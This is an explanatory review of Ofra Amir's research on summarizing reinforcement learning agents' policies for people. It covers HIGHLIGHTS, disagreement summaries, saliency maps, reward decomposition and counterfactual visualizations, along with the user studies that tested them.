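# Ofra Amir's research on summarizing agent policies for people

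## The problem Amir set out: describing a whole policy to the person who uses it

Ofra Amir is a computer scientist at the Technion in Haifa, Israel. She studies how to show people what an artificial agent will do, so that they can choose between agents, work alongside them and take over when necessary. She has bachelor's and master's degrees in information systems engineering from Ben-Gurion University and a PhD in computer science from Harvard, where she was then a postdoctoral researcher and lecturer, according to the biography for her talk *Agent Strategy Summarization* (2020). She joined the Technion in 2017, a year after her doctorate, according to its *Ofra Amir* page, and its *Academic Staff* list shows her as an associate professor in the Faculty of Data and Decision Sciences. The European Research Council is funding her project CONVEY with €1,470,250 from January 2023 to December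 2027, according to the European Commission's *Conveying Agent Behavior to People* page.

### The basic terms, with a self-driving car

A self-driving car's state at any moment includes its speed, the weather, and the distance to whatever its cameras and radars detect. The car takes an action, such as braking or holding its speed, which brings it into a new state and earns it a reward. The reward is a number that the designers assign to outcomes, such as a small positive number for progress and a large negative one for a collision. In reinforcement learning, the agent (here, the car) repeats this loop and adjusts its behavior to increase its total reward. Training produces a policy, which is a rule for choosing an action in each state. A trajectory is a series of consecutive states and the actions the car took in them, such as the eight seconds in which it nears a crossing, slows and turns.

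Amir's methods rely heavily on the Q-value. Saulières (2025), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, defines Q(s, a) as the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. Suppose the agent is driving a car and a child runs into the road. Braking might have a Q-value of 40 and holding speed one of −900 (these numbers are invented). On an empty motorway, the same two actions might have values of 52 and 51. The gap between the values shows how much the choice matters in that state, and HIGHLIGHTS, Amir's best-known method, uses this gap to select clips of an agent's behavior.

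Agents can learn these values by trial. In the algorithm called Q-learning, each step moves the old estimate part of the way towards the reward just received plus the best value available in the next state, s′:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward, α sets the size of the correction, and γ makes later rewards count for less. The Q-values are the agent's own estimates, so they can be very wrong if the car is badly trained.

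An explanation of the car's behavior can be local, covering one decision, or global, covering many situations. A passenger who asks why the car just braked wants a local explanation, while a buyer who asks how it copes with children, burst tires and fog wants a global one.

### The argument of the two position papers

Amir, Finale Doshi-Velez of Harvard and David Sarne of Bar-Ilan University argued that most explanation methods justify a single decision after the agent has made it, and that researchers had neglected people's need to also know beforehand how an agent is likely to behave. They stated the problem in a five-page paper, *Agent Strategy Summarization* (2018), and expanded on it in *Summarizing agent strategies* (2019).

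They name three situations in which that knowledge is useful. The first is choosing between interchangeable systems (their example is Siri, Cortana and Alexa). The second is working with an agent, as a surgeon does with a surgical robot, which people do better if they know its strengths and weaknesses. The third is deciding how much autonomy to give an agent.

Amir and her co-authors think it would not work to publish the car's design or to list what the car does in every state. People find it hard to predict a system's behavior from its logic. According to the psychologist Donald Norman's 1983 observations, which the papers cite, people's mental models (their own pictures of how a system works and what it will do) are incomplete and unstable, and people are poor at using them to make predictions. The state space is also far too large to list in full, and even an experienced driver has never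 considered many of the situations in it. Tools for querying a policy already existed, but users have to know what to ask. Amir and her co-authors therefore propose a policy summary (the papers call it a strategy summary), which shows what the agent does in a small selection of situations.

Machine learning already had global methods, such as SP-LIME, which picks a varied set of classified examples to show a user. Amir and colleagues argue that such methods handle one-off classifications. They don't account for rewards or for how one action leads to the next state, which is most of what matters in driving.

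Autonomy raises the question of trust, and more trust is not always better. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" under uncertainty and vulnerability. Trust is appropriate when it matches what the automation can do. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty trusted their navigation system too much. When it malfunctioned, nobody intervened, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Distrust led some paper-mill operators to reject automated controllers that could have helped them. Lee and See also distinguish trust, an attitude, from reliance, a behavior, since an operator may trust a system and still lack the time to engage it.

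Amir and her co-authors hypothesize more loosely that summaries will help people form mental models and so facilitate trust and collaboration. But a summary can facilitate unwarranted trust, as a reel of a bad driver's best moments would, so Lee and See's standard is a stricter test of a summary.

### A framework and a set of measures

Amir and colleagues split the work of summarizing into three parts.

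State extraction selects the situations to show. Given a simulator of the agent, the task is to choose k states, each paired with the action the agent takes there. The designer either fixes k or looks for the smallest set that gives some guarantee, such as coverage of the state space. The choice can favor states where a wrong action would have serious consequences, states unlike those already chosen, states the agent will often meet, or states where two candidate agents would act differently. It can also draw on human judgment. People program their own agents for the same task, and the points where those programs branch show which distinctions people care about. The 2019 paper added another criterion, how well someone could rebuild the whole policy from the chosen examples.

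State representation turns the agent's internal data into something a person can read. A car's state may hold thousands of sensor readings, but a viewer needs only the road, the child and the ball. The papers suggest that domain experts could decide what to merge, or that clustering could group the states in which many different strategies take a similar action, though they describe this as hard.

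The interface presents the summary in a form that suits the agent: video clips work for a car or a home robot, while an investment agent may need text or charts. Automatic selection can miss what a particular user cares about, so Amir and her coauthors call for interfaces that let the user steer the summary or ask about a specific situation in ordinary language.

For judging a summary, the 2019 paper lists these measures:

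- the computing cost of producing it, which matters if users request new summaries as they go;
- how accurately a person, or a simulated learner, predicts the agent's actions in situations the summary left out;
- how well they grasp the agent's rewards, that is, its goals;
- how well a person and the agent perform together afterwards;
- whether a person can tell which of several agents will do better, and spot an agent's blind spots;
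- how well people feel they understand the agent, and whether that confidence goes with correct predictions;
- the mental effort the summary demands.

A summary might improve viewers' predictions but exhaust them, or it might leave them confident but wrong. A study that collects only ratings would miss the second problem.

CONVEY continues this program. According to CORDIS's *Helping humans understand AI agent behaviour*, it aims to fill three gaps in explainable AI: most methods explain one-shot decisions, most ignore the needs and characteristics of the particular user, and most are not interactive. The project also covers teams of agents, which the 2019 paper left as an open problem.

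The position papers make a good case that the need exists, but argument alone cannot settle whether a dozen well-chosen scenes would meet it. That depends on how people generalize from the scenes they see to the ones they don't.

### Two ways to rebuild a policy from examples

In *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (2019), a collaboration between Amir's group and Doshi-Velez's, Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues treated a summary as teaching material. They assumed a particular type of learner and chose a fixed number of examples from which that learner would reconstruct the policy as closely as possible. It is an open question which type of learner people are. Earlier work by Sandy Huang and colleagues had assumed that people infer an agent's rewards.

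A learner of that kind watches the car go two streets out of its way to avoid a school at noon, concludes that it gives more weight to avoiding risk near children than to saving time, and predicts what it would do near a playground. Engineers call this inverse reinforcement learning. But the car might instead have taken the detour to avoid speed bumps. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a robotics textbook, explains that several reward functions can produce the same best policy, so behavior alone does not identify the reward.

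Lage and her co-authors modeled the reward as a weighted sum of features of the state, with weights w. Write μ(s, a) for the features the agent can expect to accumulate, with later ones discounted, if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. Whenever the agent takes a in preference to another action a′, the weights must satisfy

w · μ(s, a) ≥ w · μ(s, a′)

so each example rules out some possible rewards. Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2021), in *Machine Teaching for Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a neat case. A delivery robot pays one point per action. If it takes a detour of two extra actions around mud, mud must cost it at least two points; if it completes a delivery that takes ten actions, the delivery must be worth at least ten. The selection algorithm keeps adding the trajectory that covers the most remaining constraints, until the examples pin down the reward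 as tightly as the full policy would, or until the budget runs out.

The other kind of learner uses a form of imitation learning that doesn't involve rewards. It finds the examples most similar to the new situation and predicts the same action. Lage and colleagues modeled this as a network of states with links weighted by similarity, through which known actions spread to unlabeled neighbors. Their algorithm adds examples one at a time, each time choosing the one that leaves the fewest wrong predictions for the other states.

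### When the summary suits a different learner

The simulations tested both kinds of summary on both kinds of learner in three settings: a 9-by-9 grid of tiles with different rewards, a small Pac-Man board with one ghost and one food pellet, and a simulator of HIV treatment with six biomarkers and two drugs to switch on or off. Learners generally did best with summaries made for their own kind. In the grid, a mismatch made predictions much worse. For the pair of grid summaries that the team later showed to people, matched learners predicted 63% and 91% of the remaining actions correctly, while mismatched learners predicted 20% and 24%. The team picked that pair because it displayed the pattern, so these figures are not an estimate of the effect's usual size.

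There were two exceptions. In Pac-Man, the reward-inferring learner did about as well with a summary made for copying. In the HIV simulator, the copying learner predicted actions poorly from one reward-based summary but still produced a policy that performed nearly as well as the original, so a learner can come close to an agent's results without predicting its actions well. *Toward Robust Policy Summarization*, a shorter companion paper by Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), also found that some summaries in Pac-Man and the HIV simulator worked fairly well for a learner they weren't made for, while none did in the grid.

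These results concern two algorithms. They show that the best summary can depend on the learner, but not which learner a person resembles.

The team recruited 147 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each person saw one kind of summary for either the grid or the HIV simulator. The researchers disguised the disease and drug names. After a comprehension quiz and a practice round, participants predicted the agent's action in nine new states with the summary still on the screen, then described how they had decided.

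| Setting | Summary made for | People | Mean accuracy | Matched simulated learner | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIV simulator | copying | 37 | 0.45 | 0.67 | 0.25 |
| HIV simulator | inferring rewards | 35 | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.25 |
| Grid | copying | 36 | 0.38 | 0.78 | 0.20 |
| Grid | inferring rewards | 39 | 0.37 | 1.00 | 0.20 |

In the HIV setting, 78% of participants described some form of copying, and one described inferring rewards. The copying summary helped them, and the difference was statistically significant (P < 0.001). This result supports matching the summary to the user.

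The results from the grid did not support this. Of the descriptions, 27% suggested inferring rewards ("the computer seems to be always working towards a blue square"), 15% suggested copying, and the rest were too vague to classify. The kind of summary made no significant difference, even among the people who inferred rewards. Those people scored far better than the copiers (0.66 against 0.27), but there were only 20 of them and 11 copiers, and they were grouped by what they wrote afterwards. People who understood the agent better probably also wrote clearer accounts of its goal.

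The HIV result may also reflect a difference in how varied the summaries were. The copying summary showed twelve separate states, while the reward summary showed trajectories of three consecutive states each, and consecutive states tend to resemble one another. Because the study used one summary of each kind per setting, its results can't distinguish an effect of less variety from a mismatch in reasoning.

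People also did much worse than the simulated learners in every case, and their written answers suggest one cause. Some participants thought the grid agent was heading for the center of the screen, although the instructions said it responded only to tile color, so they were reasoning about features that neither algorithm used. The participants were also paid online workers solving small puzzles, and they would not have to rely on an agent afterwards. A clinician who knows the biomarkers might reason quite differently; Lage and colleagues suspect that people copy more when a subject is unfamiliar.

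Later work supports the worry about assuming how people learn. In a study with 54 participants, Lee and colleagues compared demonstrations that would give low, medium or maximum information to an ideal learner who infers rewards. People found the best route in 67%, 65% and 61% of the tests respectively, with no significant difference, and they tended to rate the maximum-information demonstrations as less informative. Participants' comments in this study and a companion study with 108 people showed both styles of reasoning, and a few participants seemed to switch between them.

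Qian, Huang and Unhelkar responded in *PPS* (2024) with a system that first asks each user to predict a robot's action in selected situations. It estimates from the answers which policy the user has in mind, then chooses examples to correct the user's understanding. They reported a benefit in simulations and in a randomized study with 30 people. Other work still starts from rewards. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning Approach for Policy Summarization* (2025) selects demonstrations according to the user's current belief about the agent's reward. Only one of the 72 people in the HIV study described thinking in terms of rewards.

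## Experiments in which people choose between agents: HIGHLIGHTS and disagreement summaries

HIGHLIGHTS picks the moments when the agent's choice of action matters most and leaves viewers to interpret them, without assuming whether people copy examples or infer rewards. Ofra Amir developed it with Dan Amir of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. In *HIGHLIGHTS*, Amir and Amir (2018) tested it by asking people which of two agents should play a game for them. They compare a summary to the highlight videos that scouting agencies make of athletes, but say it should also include failures.

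### How HIGHLIGHTS picks its clips

The method scores each state by the gap between the agent's best and worst options:

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

The score comes from research on agents that teach other agents. In *Teaching on a Budget*, Torrey and Taylor (2013) let a trained agent advise a learner a limited number of times, and one of their methods saved the advice for states that scored above a threshold. They took the formula from Clouse, who had earlier used it to estimate a learner's confidence. They thought it measured importance better when the Q-values came from a fully trained agent. The main weakness of HIGHLIGHTS is that it uses the Q-values of the agent it is summarizing, even if that agent is badly trained.

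HIGHLIGHTS works as follows:

1. Run the agent in a simulator and compute I(s) at every step.
2. Keep states until the summary holds k of them. After that, a new state gets in only if it scores strictly higher than the lowest-scoring state in the summary, which it replaces.
3. Add the states just before and after each chosen state, so that the viewer sees a clip and not a frozen moment.
4. After choosing a state, ignore the next stretch of play, so that clips don't overlap.

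Amir and Amir used five clips drawn from 50 simulated games. Each clip had 40 states, ten of them after the important state, and they left a gap of 50 states between clips. Because of the gap, the program can miss a more important state that comes soon after the one it has just chosen. The program needs little memory, since it stores only the current clip and the k best clips so far.

The most important states in a game often look alike, and a viewer learns little more from five clips of the same narrow escape than from one. A variant, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, therefore compares each new state with the most similar state already in the summary and replaces the old state if the new one scores higher. This requires a way to measure how similar two states are.

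Suppose a Pacman agent can move in four directions and the summary can hold two clips. The agent reaches four states in the order below. The numbers are invented, and the states are far enough apart that the gap does not matter.

| State | Q-values of the four moves | Best minus worst | Best minus second-best |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: a quiet junction | 10, 9, 9, 8 | 2 | 1 |
| B: ghosts closing in on three sides | 12, 3, 5, 4 | 9 | 7 |
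| C: a junction like A, with a ghost on one side | 7, 1, 6, 6 | 6 | 1 |
| D: almost the same as B | 11, 3, 4, 4 | 8 | 7 |

Both versions start with A and B. When C arrives, HIGHLIGHTS compares its score of 6 with the lowest in the summary, A's 2, and replaces A. D then replaces C because its score is 8, leaving B and D, which are near duplicates. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV also replaces A with C, because C resembles A and has a higher score. But D resembles B and has a lower score, 8 against 9, so HIGHLIGHTS-DIV doesn't add it and the summary ends up with B and C.

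The last column shows a later version of the score, the best Q-value minus the second-best. Huber, Weitz and colleagues, including Amir, repeated the choice task in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior* (2021). They needed this version of the score for Atari Pacman, which has nine actions, including diagonals and doing nothing. Some actions overlap; for example, "left" and "up-left" often have the same effect. Two of the three agents clearly avoided certain actions. An agent that rarely tries an action learns little about its value, so the lowest Q-value in a state may be arbitrary. The second-best action is more likely to be one the agent has tried.

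But the new score underrates states like C, which falls from 6 to 1 because three of its four moves are fine and only one is disastrous. C no longer outscores the uneventful A, so HIGHLIGHTS-DIV would now keep A instead. Overlapping actions also cause trouble. If "left" and "up-left" are equally good ways to escape a ghost, the gap between them is close to zero, however deadly the other seven actions are.

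### The Pacman experiments

Amir and Amir trained three Pacman agents for 200, 400 and 2,000 episodes (complete games). The agents averaged 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points, respectively. For scale, random play earned about 250 points in Torrey and Taylor's version of the game, and a perfect game was worth 5,600.

Forty people took part in the first experiment and 48 in the second, all through Amazon Mechanical Turk. After a quiz on the rules, they watched summaries of two agents, with the score hidden, and chose one to play for them. They earned $1.50 plus 10 cents for each correct choice. Every participant judged all three pairs of agents with each of three kinds of summary.

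The first experiment compared HIGHLIGHTS with two simpler summaries. One showed the first five clips of the agent's play, which is what a viewer would see before running out of time, and the other showed five random clips. The second experiment replaced the first-clips summary with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV.

Amir and Amir report the results as odds ratios. An odds ratio of 2.38 would raise a person's accuracy from 60% to about 78%.

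| Comparison | Experiment | Odds ratio for a correct choice | Where the difference was significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIGHLIGHTS against first clips | 1 | 12.09 | all three pairs |
| HIGHLIGHTS against random clips | 1 | 2.38 | one pair |
| HIGHLIGHTS against random clips | 2 | 3.06 | all three pairs |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV against random clips | 2 | 5.15 | the three pairs taken together |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV against HIGHLIGHTS | 2 | 4.2 (200 against 400 episodes) | that pair only |

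The largest figure is due in large part to how bad the first clips were. The best agent took more risks early in the game, and participants who saw only its opening thought it reckless. One expected it to die before the weakest agent because of its "risky turns". Random clips are a fairer comparison, and HIGHLIGHTS had a much smaller advantage over them. According to the main results of the first experiment, this advantage was significant only for the agents trained for 400 and 2,000 episodes, although a later passage refers to that pair as the difficult one. Amir and Amir explain the result by saying that the 200- and 400-episode agents are hard to tell apart with any summary, while the 200- and 2,000-episode agents are easy to tell apart even with random clips.

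HIGHLIGHTS-DIV beat plain HIGHLIGHTS only on the hardest pair, and participants' comments suggest why. Its summary of the 200-episode agent included a clip of Pacman being eaten, while its summary of the 400-episode agent showed Pacman eating ghosts. People also did worse with plain HIGHLIGHTS on this pair than the first experiment's participants had, which makes HIGHLIGHTS-DIV look better by comparison, but the difference was still significant when Amir and Amir pooled the HIGHLIGHTS answers from both experiments. A bigger concern is that each agent's HIGHLIGHTS and HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips were the same for everyone who saw them, and only the random clips varied. The result for the hardest pair therefore rests on many people's judgments of very few clips, and another run of the simulator might not have produced a clip of Pacman being eaten.

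Participants also rated which of two summaries of the same agent was more helpful. They tended to prefer HIGHLIGHTS to the simpler summaries, but the preference was significant only for the best agent. A weak agent has few skills to show, so any selection of clips looks much the same.

### Confidence and accuracy

Amir and Amir also asked people how confident they were in each choice, and their confidence often didn't match their accuracy. In the first experiment, people comparing the 400- and 2,000-episode agents chose more accurately with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips but were no more confident. For the other two pairs, people were significantly more confident with random clips in one case and with HIGHLIGHTS in the other. Amir and Amir label both results "low-difficulty", so it's unclear which belongs to which pair.

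In the second experiment, people again chose better with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips, but were no more confident. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV made people more confident than plain HIGHLIGHTS did on the hardest pair of agents, where they also chose better, and on the easiest pair, where they didn't. Amir and Amir suspect that viewers think a short summary is enough because they don't know what it left out. If so, viewers need not only better clips but also a way to find out what else the agent does.

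### What the score can miss

HIGHLIGHTS may miss important states when an agent is badly trained, because it scores states using the agent's own Q-values. For example, a self-driving car that has never learned that children run out from between parked vehicles will give braking and holding speed similar Q-values on streets where this could happen. Those states then score close to zero, and the summary leaves out the clip that a buyer most needs. Amir and Amir acknowledge the problem and suggest combining the scores of several agents.

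Amir and Amir also noted that the best-minus-worst score makes little sense when there are many actions, since an agent may never consider the worst one. They added that the clips don't show how often a situation comes up, so viewers may give too much weight to one dramatic event. They guessed that people comparing two agents would do better with clips of situations where the agents act differently, and Ofra Amir later built a method around that idea.

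### Summaries of where two agents disagree

Amitai and Amir (2022), in *I Don't Think So*, argued that separate summaries can make agents hard to compare, and proposed a joint summary called DISAGREEMENTS. Suppose a buyer is choosing between two self-driving cars that both drive well. Both cars will probably treat a child in the road as the most important moment of a trip, and both will brake, so their HIGHLIGHTS clips will look alike even if one of them tailgates on the motorway. If the clips show different situations, such as one car at a crossing and the other in fog, the buyer can't tell how either would have handled the other's situation.

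One agent, the Leader, plays the game in a simulator. At each state, the program also checks which action the other agent, the Disagreer, would choose. When the two agents' choices differ, the program lets the Disagreer play alone for a few steps, records where it ends up, and then returns it to the state where they disagreed. The Disagreer follows the Leader again until the next disagreement. After ten games the agents swap roles, because the Leader's choices determine which situations come up.

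This produces far more disagreements than anyone could watch, so the program ranks them by their consequences. Different agents' Q-values can be on different scales, so it first rescales each agent's values to run from 0 to 1. An agent's value for a state is its highest rescaled Q-value there, and V(s) is the sum of the two agents' values. If the Leader's path ends in state x and the Disagreer's in state y, the importance of the disagreement is

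|V(x) − V(y)|

The program evaluates the end of each path because many disagreements make no lasting difference. Two driving agents may disagree over whether to overtake on the left or the right and still reach the same position a few seconds later.

If the agents rate the Leader's end state at 0.9 and 0.8 and the Disagreer's at 0.4 and 0.3, the sums are 1.7 and 0.7, so the disagreement scores 1.0 and ranks high. If each agent instead rates its own end state at 0.9 and the other's at 0.3, both sums are 1.2 and the disagreement scores zero. The ranking therefore favors disagreements where both agents prefer the same outcome over those where each prefers its own. This makes it more suitable for finding the better agent than for describing how two agents differ.

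### The Frogger and highway studies

Amitai and Amir first tested the method on Frogger, a game in which a frog has to cross a busy road and then a river by jumping on logs. The three agents were all decent players. The expert averaged 110,000 points, one that was worse at perceiving oncoming cars averaged 55,000, and one with half the training averaged 50,000. They randomly assigned 74 people to see either HIGHLIGHTS (with the best-minus-second-best score) or disagreement summaries, and paid a bonus for each correct choice.

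People chose correctly more often with disagreement summaries for all three pairs. In an earlier version of the paper, Amitai and Amir report the effect sizes as rank-biserial correlations of 0.488, 0.486 and 0.244. When answers are either right or wrong, this measure equals the difference between the two groups' success rates, so the gain was about 49 percentage points for each pair that included the expert (p < 0.0001) and 24 points for the pair of weaker agents (p = 0.018).

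Many people in the HIGHLIGHTS group thought the expert was indecisive, apparently because one of the five clips showed its frog hopping between logs. The expert scored about twice as many points as either rival, but they seem to have missed this because of that clip.

The two kinds of summary differed in presentation as well as in the choice of situations. Disagreement videos showed both agents on screen together, and the researchers slowed the videos down to make them easier to follow. HIGHLIGHTS viewers watched a separate video of each agent. The study therefore can't separate the benefit of choosing better situations from the benefit of seeing both agents in the same situation.

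The second study used simulated cars on a highway, none of them better or worse than the others. Amitai and Amir rewarded one car for speed and a clear lane ahead, one for keeping its distance from other vehicles, and one for speed and staying in the right-hand lane. Forty-five people saw both kinds of summary and said which car showed a given trait more strongly. They did significantly better with disagreement summaries for one pair (p = 0.014), but mostly because the HIGHLIGHTS clips of the distance-keeping car happened to show it only in the right-hand lane. They did worse with disagreement summaries on one question about the other pair, though not significantly. The ranking does not account for differences in taste, which may partly explain this weaker result. People's confidence and satisfaction did not differ significantly between the two methods in either study.

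The method also depends on agents having a short list of possible actions. Two cars that can turn the wheel to any angle will hardly ever choose exactly the same one, so checking whether their actions match would flag nearly every state. *Conveying Autonomous Robot Capabilities through Contrasting Behaviour Summaries*, a 2023 paper on comparing robots, notes that earlier summary methods share this limit and proposes measuring how far two agents' behavior diverges.

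### Old and new versions of the same agent

*Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) later provided some evidence on whether the choice of situation matters when the display stays the same. Participants corrected an agent's moves in a small grid with colored balls to collect and lava to avoid. After each of five rounds, the system proposed a new policy, the one from a trained set that best matched the corrections. Three groups then watched the old and new policies side by side and decided which to keep. One group saw them on the board where they had just corrected the agent, another on a random board, and the third on the board where the two policies' scores differed most. A fourth group saw no comparison and received every update automatically. The analysis covered 280 people.

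Participants who saw the board with the largest difference were best at picking the policy that scored higher across 18 boards, and they significantly outperformed the random-board group (p < 0.0001). Both groups watched the policies side by side, so the choice of situation seems to matter. The benefit was greatest when the update had made the agent worse. In those cases, the largest-difference group chose correctly 72.7% of the time, while people who saw the board they had just corrected did so 42.0% of the time, which is below chance. People who had just corrected the agent seem to have assumed that their advice had helped.

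People's satisfaction again did not match their accuracy. The three groups that saw comparisons were about equally satisfied overall. People who saw the board they had corrected rated the display higher on how well it showed the effect of their feedback, but they were worse at judging the new policy overall.

Solomon and colleagues chose the most revealing board using the same scoring rule they had given participants, which a real system might not know. A system that knew exactly what its user wanted could test both policies itself and reject the worse one. People's judgment is most useful when the system doesn't know their preferences, but then it can't choose boards this way. The disagreement method avoids this problem by relying on the agents' own value estimates, though those can be wrong.

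### Choosing an agent and predicting it

A choice task has a correct answer, and the bonus gives people a reason to look for it, so the task can expose summaries that people like but that mislead them. Huber and colleagues use it to measure appropriate trust, separately from people's mental models. That interpretation is generous because the task only compares agents. Someone can correctly choose the better of two dangerous drivers and still trust it far too much.

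Choosing between two agents also requires little understanding of them. Guessing gets half the answers right, and one vivid clip can be enough to decide. Some Pacman participants judged agents by how much of the board they had cleared. A buyer who sees one car brake for a child and another drive on might rightly prefer the first without knowing what it would do if a ball rolled into the road. Someone who has to decide when to take the wheel needs to know what the car would do in such cases.

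## Experiments on whether people grasp an agent's reasons and goals

A clip of a car braking as a ball rolls into the road doesn't show why it braked. The car might have reacted to the ball, to a parked van that narrowed the lane, or to a reward for driving slowly, and each reason implies different behavior on a street with a child and no van. Amir and her co-authors have tried four ways of conveying an agent's reasons. Three add a local explanation to selected moments: a map of what influenced the decision, a chart of the rewards the agent expects, or a video of what would have followed from another action. The fourth replaces the clips with a description written by a language model.

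### Coloring what influenced a decision

A saliency map colors the parts of an image that most influenced a decision. Huber and colleagues made theirs with layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards through the agent's neural network. It starts from the action's Q-value and divides it among the neurons that fed into it, in proportion to their contributions. If a neuron's share is 10 and its two inputs contributed 3 and 2, they receive 6 and 4. The division continues layer by layer until every pixel has a share, and the shares still add up to the Q-value. On a Pacman board this colored nearly everything, so the team used a variant that, in most of the image-processing layers, passes a neuron's whole share to its largest contributor. The resulting maps mostly highlight the area around Pacman.

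The team trained three Pacman agents with different rewards. One learned from the normal game score, one earned rewards only for power pills (which make the ghosts edible for a while), and one had an extra penalty for being eaten. The 133 participants each saw one of four kinds of summary, with clips chosen by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV or at random, and with or without green saliency maps. They chose the better agent in each of three pairs, described each agent's strategy, and picked up to three objects, such as ghosts or power pills, that mattered most to it. They gained points for correct objects and lost points for wrong ones.

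Without maps, people who saw HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips chose correctly in an average of 2.1 of the 3 comparisons, against 1.63 for those who saw random clips (p = 0.014). Guessing would average 1.5. The HIGHLIGHTS-DIV group also had higher object scores, averaging 2.5 against 1.5 for the random-clip group (p = 0.008).

Saliency maps did not significantly improve performance on either task, though two results came close. With random clips, maps raised the share of correct choices from 54% to 65% (p = 0.062). With HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips, they raised the score for written descriptions from 1.50 to 2.13 (p = 0.088), mainly because more people noticed that the agents responded to Pacman's immediate surroundings. The p-values appear to come from one-sided tests, which test only for improvement, so both results would be weaker under two-sided tests. The maps may also have done some harm, which one-sided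 tests can't detect. With random clips, object scores averaged 0.73 with maps and 1.5 without.

The object score is only a rough measure of whether people understood the agents' goals. Pacman counted as a correct answer for every agent, because its position was the agents' main source of information. Nobody can yet determine a network's true reasons, so two of the researchers chose the correct answers in advance, based largely on the rewards.

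Participants' comments suggest that the maps did so little partly because the green areas were hard to follow in a moving video. People mentioned these areas in fewer than a third of the reasons they gave for their answers. In the pilot studies, some people thought widely spread highlighting meant an agent was good because it seemed to be considering more information, when in fact the agent had not yet learned what mattered. Participants with AI training did choose better with maps, but there were only four or five of them in each group.

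The team also tested the maps by scrambling parts of the network, and found that the maps depended on what the network had learned but not on the particular action they were supposed to explain. Such a map can show that the area to Pacman's left influenced the agent without showing why it went left instead of right.

### Splitting the expected reward into parts

Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, replaced the maps with bar charts. Reward decomposition splits a Q-value into one part for each type of reward, c:

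Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a)

Suppose a car earns rewards for making progress and loses them for collisions, and a child runs into the road. With invented numbers, its Q-values might split like this:

| Action | Progress | Collisions | Total Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 45 | −5 | 40 |
| Hold speed | 60 | −960 | −900 |

The totals show only that the car estimates a better outcome from braking, while the parts show that it gives up 15 points of progress to avoid a large expected loss from a collision.

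The network learns a separate estimate for each type of reward during training, and the agent picks the action whose estimates have the highest sum. The bars therefore show the numbers the agent uses to decide, while a saliency map is a reconstruction made afterwards. However, designers have to build the agent this way from the start and divide its reward into parts that mean something to people. In a check on the highway game, the agent learned no worse with this design.

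Septon and colleagues ran two studies, one with simulated highway cars (127 participants after screening) and one with Pacman (159). The cars earned different rewards for speeding up, changing lanes and being in the right-hand lane. The Pacman agents favored normal pills, power pills or edible blue ghosts. Participants saw situations chosen either by a version of HIGHLIGHTS or at random, with or without reward bars. They then compared the rewards in pairs and judged which one the agent prioritized, or whether it was indifferent.

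Reward bars significantly improved people's answers in both games, regardless of how the situations were chosen (p < 0.02 on the highway and p < 0.001 in Pacman). HIGHLIGHTS helped significantly only in Pacman without the bars (p = 0.002). Adding HIGHLIGHTS to the bars made no significant difference overall.

Combining HIGHLIGHTS videos with bars may have helped when an agent's preferences were close. For a car that earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes, people's success rate was 0.55 with both methods, 0.44 with bars and random situations, and 0.26 with HIGHLIGHTS videos alone. For the Pacman agent that slightly favored blue ghosts over normal pills, the rates were 0.31, 0.20 and 0.30. But the differences are uncertain, and none of the Pacman rates is better than chance, since guessing among three possible answers would get about a third right.

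Septon and colleagues give several reasons why bars might work where saliency maps had failed. A bar shows what the agent expects to gain, whereas viewers of a map have to work out how a colored region affected the decision. The researchers also showed the bars beside still images, because Huber and colleagues had found that people struggled to read maps in videos.

Participants in the two studies also answered different questions. Those who had to say which reward an agent favored saw a chart of its expected rewards, and Septon and colleagues acknowledge that the method may have suited the task too well. The overlap between chart and task was greater in Pacman. The reward for each item didn't reveal an agent's preferences, because a board has far more normal pills than power pills or ghosts, so the researchers determined the correct answers by watching the agents' Q-values and actions over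 several games. The bars therefore showed participants some of the same information the researchers had used.

### Showing what would have happened otherwise

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023) introduced COViz, a method that shows the outcome of the agent's action next to the outcome of one it didn't take. Unlike a bar chart of what the agent expects, this shows what its choice leads to. COViz adapts the disagreement method to a single agent. At each state, the program makes the agent take its second-best action and then follow its own policy for a few more steps. In a driving example, a red rectangle marks the car that takes the alternative action. If the real car moves into the right-hand lane behind a truck while the marked one stays left and pulls ahead, the viewer can infer that the agent's policy favors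 the right-hand lane over speed.

The program can do this for any state the agent visits. To make a summary, it ranks the states by their end points, as the disagreement method does. Ranking them by the gap between Q-values, as HIGHLIGHTS does, worked badly. In the states chosen this way, the car had such a strong incentive to return to its original path that it undid the forced action at once, and the two videos looked almost the same.

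Amitai and colleagues tested COViz, reward bars and the two combined on three highway cars with different preferences. In the first study, three groups each saw one kind of explanation, and a fourth saw clips with no explanation. In the second, every participant saw all three kinds. The table gives the share of questions about the cars' preferences that people answered correctly.

| Explanation | Study 1 (115 people) | Study 2 (49 people) |
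|---|---|---|
| Clips only | 0.31 | – |
| COViz | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Reward bars | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| COViz and reward bars | 0.64 | 0.63 |

Combining COViz with reward bars significantly outperformed either method alone in both studies (p < 0.001), and the two methods did not differ significantly from each other. In the second study, people always saw the combination last, so practice might have helped them, but practice can't explain the result of the first study. The gain was largest for a car that most favored changing lanes and keeping right, two behaviors that tended to occur together.

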